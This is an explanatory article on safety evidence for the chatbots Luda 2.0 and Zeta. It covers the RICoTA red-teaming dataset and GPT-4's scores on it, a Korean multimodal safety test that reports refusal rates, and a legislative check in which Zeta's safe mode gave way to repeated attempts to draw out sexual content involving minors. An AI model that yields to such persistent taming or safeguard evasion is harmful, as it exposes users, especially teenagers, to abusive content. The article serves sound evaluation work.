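All the figures on the safety of Luda 2.0 come from Scatter Lab. Outsiders have published two tests connected to Luda, but neither was run on Luda 2.0. Four researchers used conversations with Luda 1.0 to test GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and the office of a South Korean legislator tested Zeta, Scatter Lab's newer service.

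### 609 conversations as exam questions

In *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) turned forum posts from the Lee Luda Gallery into a dataset for red-teaming, or testing a system by trying to make it fail. The same four researchers had earlier compared the titles of those posts with users' tone in the chat. They dropped 30 of the 639 conversations because the original annotators had not agreed on them. Software converted the other 609 screenshots into text, and a paid worker corrected typos, deleted stray text and restored missing emojis.

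For each question, a model reads the conversation and the title of the forum post, then chooses the user's purpose from the six in the original study and explains its choice. In another version, the model identifies the type of conversation. An answer is right if it matches the human label.

Dropping the disputed conversations made the test easier, and so did including the titles, in which some users said what they had been trying to do. A chatbot in service has no such titles and must respond before the conversation is over.

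Red-teaming usually involves provoking a model and judging its replies. Choi and colleagues considered cutting the conversations short and letting the model write the next message, but found it hard to decide where to cut and which replies would be acceptable. Their questions therefore measure only whether a model recognises what a user is doing, and a model that correctly identifies an attempt at taming could still go along with it.

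### GPT-4's results

GPT-4 named the right type for 52.1 percent of the conversations, well above the 28.1 percent it would have scored by always answering "chat with friends". It named the right purpose for 38.1 percent, below the 49.3 percent it would have scored by always answering "no test". The human annotators agreed with each other on about 72 percent of purposes.

It was fairly good at recognising sexual conversations. The published scores imply that it found 63 of the 84, and 38 of the 59 about hate speech or social issues. It found only two of the 52 ice-breaking conversations, which it tended to confuse with everyday chat. The paper gives an accuracy of 0.159 for ice-breaking, but this must be a typo for 0.915, which fits the other scores.

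### Why 96.4 percent accuracy can mean little

Choi and colleagues also report accuracy for each purpose, and these figures look far better than 38.1 percent, such as 96.4 percent for attempts to extract "private information".

But only 20 of the 609 conversations belong to this category. A model that never answers "private information" would get the other 589 right, so its accuracy would be 96.7 percent, higher than GPT-4's, even though it would detect none of the attempts.

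The F1 score avoids this problem by giving no credit for the cases that a model correctly leaves alone. It combines precision, the share of the model's alarms that are right, with recall, the share of real cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4's F1 score for private information is 0.312. Together with its accuracy and the 20 real cases, this score implies that GPT-4 found five attempts, missed 15 and raised seven false alarms. Its precision was therefore 5/12, or about 0.42, and its recall was 5/20, or 0.25. The model that never flags private information has an F1 score of 0.

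Choi and colleagues nevertheless list detecting "privacy hacking" among GPT-4's strengths. That is hard to defend when GPT-4 missed three in four attempts, although 20 cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

The same calculation can be done for the other purposes. The counts of hits, misses and false alarms in this table are calculated from the published scores. The hits add up to 232, which matches the number of right answers implied by the overall accuracy of 38.1 percent.

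| Purpose | Real cases | Found | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 300 | 77 | 223 | 23 | 0.385 |
| Technical test | 109 | 53 | 56 | 130 | 0.363 |
| Test on social issues | 70 | 32 | 38 | 27 | 0.496 |
| Dating simulation or taming | 59 | 46 | 13 | 72 | 0.520 |
| Test with hate speech or harassment | 51 | 19 | 32 | 118 | 0.202 |
| Test for private information | 20 | 5 | 15 | 7 | 0.312 |

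GPT-4 was best at spotting taming, finding 46 of 59 cases, but most of the cases it flagged as taming were not. Its main weakness was mistaking ordinary conversations for some kind of test, which it did with 223 of the 300. If a company had penalised users on this basis, about 44 percent of them would have been just chatting.

Choi and colleagues report that GPT-4 also made the opposite mistake, often treating hostile attempts to draw Luda into hate speech or social controversies as harmless technical tests. This error is more dangerous for a service like Luda, because such attempts produced several of the notorious screenshots.

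### Was it the model or the question?

Choi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's built-in safety measures led it to identify too many tests. They also suggest that it lacked examples and the annotators' political and social background.

The wording of the question could explain some of the errors too. The human annotators had revised their guideline over four rounds, while GPT-4 received one line per category and no worked examples. The line for "hate speech / harassment" mentions only sexual behaviour, so a model following it literally would have had to put a racist provocation in another category. The question defined "No test" as casual conversation with "no specific purpose", which doesn't obviously fit a user who wants comfort or a date. Rerunning the test with the full guideline would show how much of the failure was due to the wording.

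These results don't measure the safety of either version of Luda. The users' messages are real, but GPT-4 did not answer them in the original conversations, and Luda 2.0's detector detects abusive content rather than a user's purpose. Scatter Lab could run that detector on the same 609 conversations and publish what it misses. That would be a better outside check than any so far, but still imperfect, because users wrote these messages to a chatbot without such a detector.

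### Newer models and another Korean test

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its scores don't show what current models can do. Nobody seems to have published RICoTA results for newer models.

Newer models appear in *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026), a Korean safety test that combines images with text. The researchers gathered social issues and posts from DC Inside, the forum that hosts the Lee Luda Gallery. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then generated topics from this material, and people checked them.

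Luda is an example in the category "anthropomorphism", which covers claims that an AI has feelings, consciousness or human-like rights. In the example, a person confesses love to Luda and becomes obsessively attached, as if to a real partner. The examples of hate speech do not mention Luda, even though hate speech led to its suspension.

The test covered 12 models. On its Korea-specific questions, the share of harmful answers in the anthropomorphism category ranged from 5.9 percent for HyperCLOVA X THINK, made by the Korean company Naver, to 31.9 percent for a version of Google's Gemma. The test has no separate score for the topic of Luda.

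These rates depend heavily on how the researchers count harmful answers. They used two AI models as judges, one of which was also among the 12 under test, and counted an answer as harmful if either judge flagged it. The average across all categories is 30.9 percent by this rule, but would be 13.8 percent if both judges had to flag an answer.

The safest models also refused the most. HyperCLOVA X THINK gave harmful answers to 10.4 percent of the Korean questions but refused 51.0 percent, while another Korean model, A.X-4.0-VL-Light, gave harmful answers to 43.0 percent and refused only 2.0 percent. A companion chatbot that refused half of its users' messages would not keep many of them. Scatter Lab's staff had described a similar trade-off when cautious labellers made Luda dull.

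### Zeta and its teenage users

According to ZDNet Korea (2026), Zeta users set a character's name, personality and world and then write a story with it, so Zeta has no single persona like Luda's. Scatter Lab wrote Luda's character and could revise it, but it has much less control over characters that users invent.

The market researcher WiseApp estimated that Koreans spent 113 million hours on the service in February 2026, more than twice as long as on ChatGPT. The estimate comes from a sample of about 80,000 smartphone users, according to Dong-A Ilbo (동아일보).

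Reports differ widely on how many of Zeta's users are teenagers. The newspaper Segye Ilbo (세계일보) reports that Scatter Lab data obtained by the legislator Hwang Jung-a put the number aged 19 or under at 380,000. The news agency Newspim gives about 920,000 teenagers for August, up from 710,000 in January. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI chatbots expose teens to toxic content as regulation lags* uses September figures from another market researcher, Mobile Index.

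| Origin of the figure | Month in 2026 | Monthly users | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter Lab | September | 1.48 million | 380,000 (26%) |
| Mobile Index | September | 1.54 million | about 895,000 (58.1%) |
| Newspim | August | about 1.58 million | about 920,000 (58.3%) |
| WiseApp | February | 4.02 million | No separate figure |

WiseApp's total is much higher than the others for no obvious reason. Scatter Lab and Mobile Index nearly agree on the total for September, so their dispute is about users' ages. "Aged 19 or under" and "teenagers" are almost the same group, so the difference in definition can't be the main cause of that dispute.

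Scatter Lab may rely on the ages that users enter, and some teenagers may claim to be older. Mobile Index's figure is an estimate and could also be wrong. If it is right, Scatter Lab's records miss about half a million teenagers. Those teenagers should still have the content filter, because Zeta gives its less restricted mode only to adults who have verified their identity. But a daily time limit for minors would not apply to a 14-year-old recorded as 20.

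### The check of the mode for minors

Zeta's default setting is "safe mode", which is supposed to block content that the law treats as harmful to young people. Hwang's office tested it under the safety standards that apply to teenagers. According to Segye Ilbo, the service produced content about sexual abuse and exploitation in conversations with characters presented as minors. Its detector blocked more than 200 messages, but some protections failed after repeated attempts, and the harmful conversation continued.

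The newspaper does not report how many messages the office sent or how many harmful ones got through, so the check can't give a failure rate. The testers were also looking for a weakness, and most teenagers presumably are not.

Still, the 200 blocked messages are only limited reassurance. If a detector caught a hypothetical 99 percent of harmful messages, and each attempt were independent, someone who made 200 attempts would have about an 87 percent chance of getting at least one through. A service therefore also has to stop people from trying indefinitely.

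Other reports support the finding that safe mode was unreliable. Korea JoongAng Daily describes a conversation in safe mode in which a user, playing a K-pop star in a scandal, mentioned suicide. The character responded with ridicule and later with pressure. In October 2025, another legislator's office set the user's age to 15 and found sexual language, talk of drugs and content glorifying suicide, according to Kookmin Ilbo's *국회 "찌질한 놈" 싸우던 날, 제타 대표만 웃었다* (2026). Neither case shows how often a typical teenager sees such content, but the company had almost a year's warning before Hwang's results came out.

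### What Scatter Lab promised

On 12 October 2026 Scatter Lab announced that by the end of the year it would limit minors to three hours of use a day and 100,000 won of spending a month, as ZDNet Korea's *韓 캐릭터챗 쌍두마차, 청소년 이용에 안전장치 건다* (2026) reports. Wrtn Technologies had announced the same limits for its rival service, Crack, a month earlier.

The time limit would mainly affect the heaviest users. Teenagers averaged just over 45 hours on Zeta in July, or about an hour and a half a day, according to Mobile Index figures in OhmyNews's *엄마들은 모르는 AI 채팅앱 세계, 중1 아이가 전한 현실*. The average teenager could double that and stay within the limit.

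Segye Ilbo lists the measures that deal with the content itself:

- penalties for repeated harmful messages in one story, from a warning to a pause and then a reset of the conversation, for all safe-mode users by 18 October
- changes in the fourth quarter to make the model less likely to write unsuitable scenes or help users evade the safeguards
- a new detector that takes the context of a conversation into account
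- monthly red-teaming
- age ratings for content

Scatter Lab had already described several of these ideas for Luda. In 2021 the company acknowledged that an innocent sentence can become offensive in context, and in 2022 Luda 2.0 had warnings and restrictions for persistent abusers. Yet in late 2026 the company was still promising a context-aware detector for Zeta, and it announced the graduated penalties only when Zeta's protection of minors was under scrutiny. Zeta may have had weaker versions of both before then.

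The Zeta check is evidence about how Scatter Lab applies what it has learned, but not about whether Luda 2.0 was safe. The two services have different characters, people use them differently, and it is unclear whether they share a detector. The check also concerned sexual content and minors, so it doesn't show whether Luda 2.0 would still insult lesbians or disabled people.

### After the check

The National Assembly called Kim Jong-yoon as a witness for its audit on 12 October, but he was abroad on business. He had attended the year before, when a row between legislators disrupted the session and nobody questioned him. At the 2026 hearing, the legislator Lee Ju-hee demanded age checks, parental consent, time limits and a crisis procedure for dangerous conversations. Kim Jong-cheol, who chairs the media regulator, agreed in principle and promised to consult other ministries about changing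 the law, according to iNews24's *이주희 "청소년 AI 챗봇 제타, 보호장치 시급"* (2026).

Existing law is poorly suited to chatbots. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the Youth Protection Act restricts only content that the authorities have designated as harmful, but a chatbot writes each reply for one user. The authorities therefore had to rely almost entirely on complaints. The Korea Communications Standards Commission had received 119 complaints about AI chatbot sites in just over three years, including 17 about Zeta, and had not finished reviewing 76 of the 119. It had one employee to handle complaints about content harmful to minors.

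On 15 October the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family confirmed that character chatbots open to teenagers gave sexual and violent replies, OhmyNews reports. The ministry asked the companies to make improvements voluntarily.

Apple may have put more pressure on Scatter Lab than the ministry did. On 7 November, Zeta announced that iPhone users could no longer download the app or make purchases in it, though installed copies and the web version still worked. ASCII.jp's *AIキャラチャット「zeta」がApp Storeから消えた？* (2026) reports that the notice gave no reason. ZDNet Korea's *애플 심사 강화에 다운 막힌 '제타'?* (2026) suggests that stricter rules for AI content may have contributed and reports that the company was in talks with Apple. On 16 November, Apple began rating AI companion apps with romantic or sexual chat as adults-only.

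By 17 November the authorities had begun a procedure to decide whether character-chat services count as media harmful to young people, according to ZDNet Korea's *'19금' 캐릭터챗 심의 초읽기* (2026). Edaily's *스캐터랩, 대표 직속 안전 전담팀 신설* (2026) reports that Scatter Lab set up a safety team on the same day, led directly by Kim Jong-yoon. Hwang's office could find out whether safe mode has improved by repeating its check and publishing the number of attempts and how many got through.
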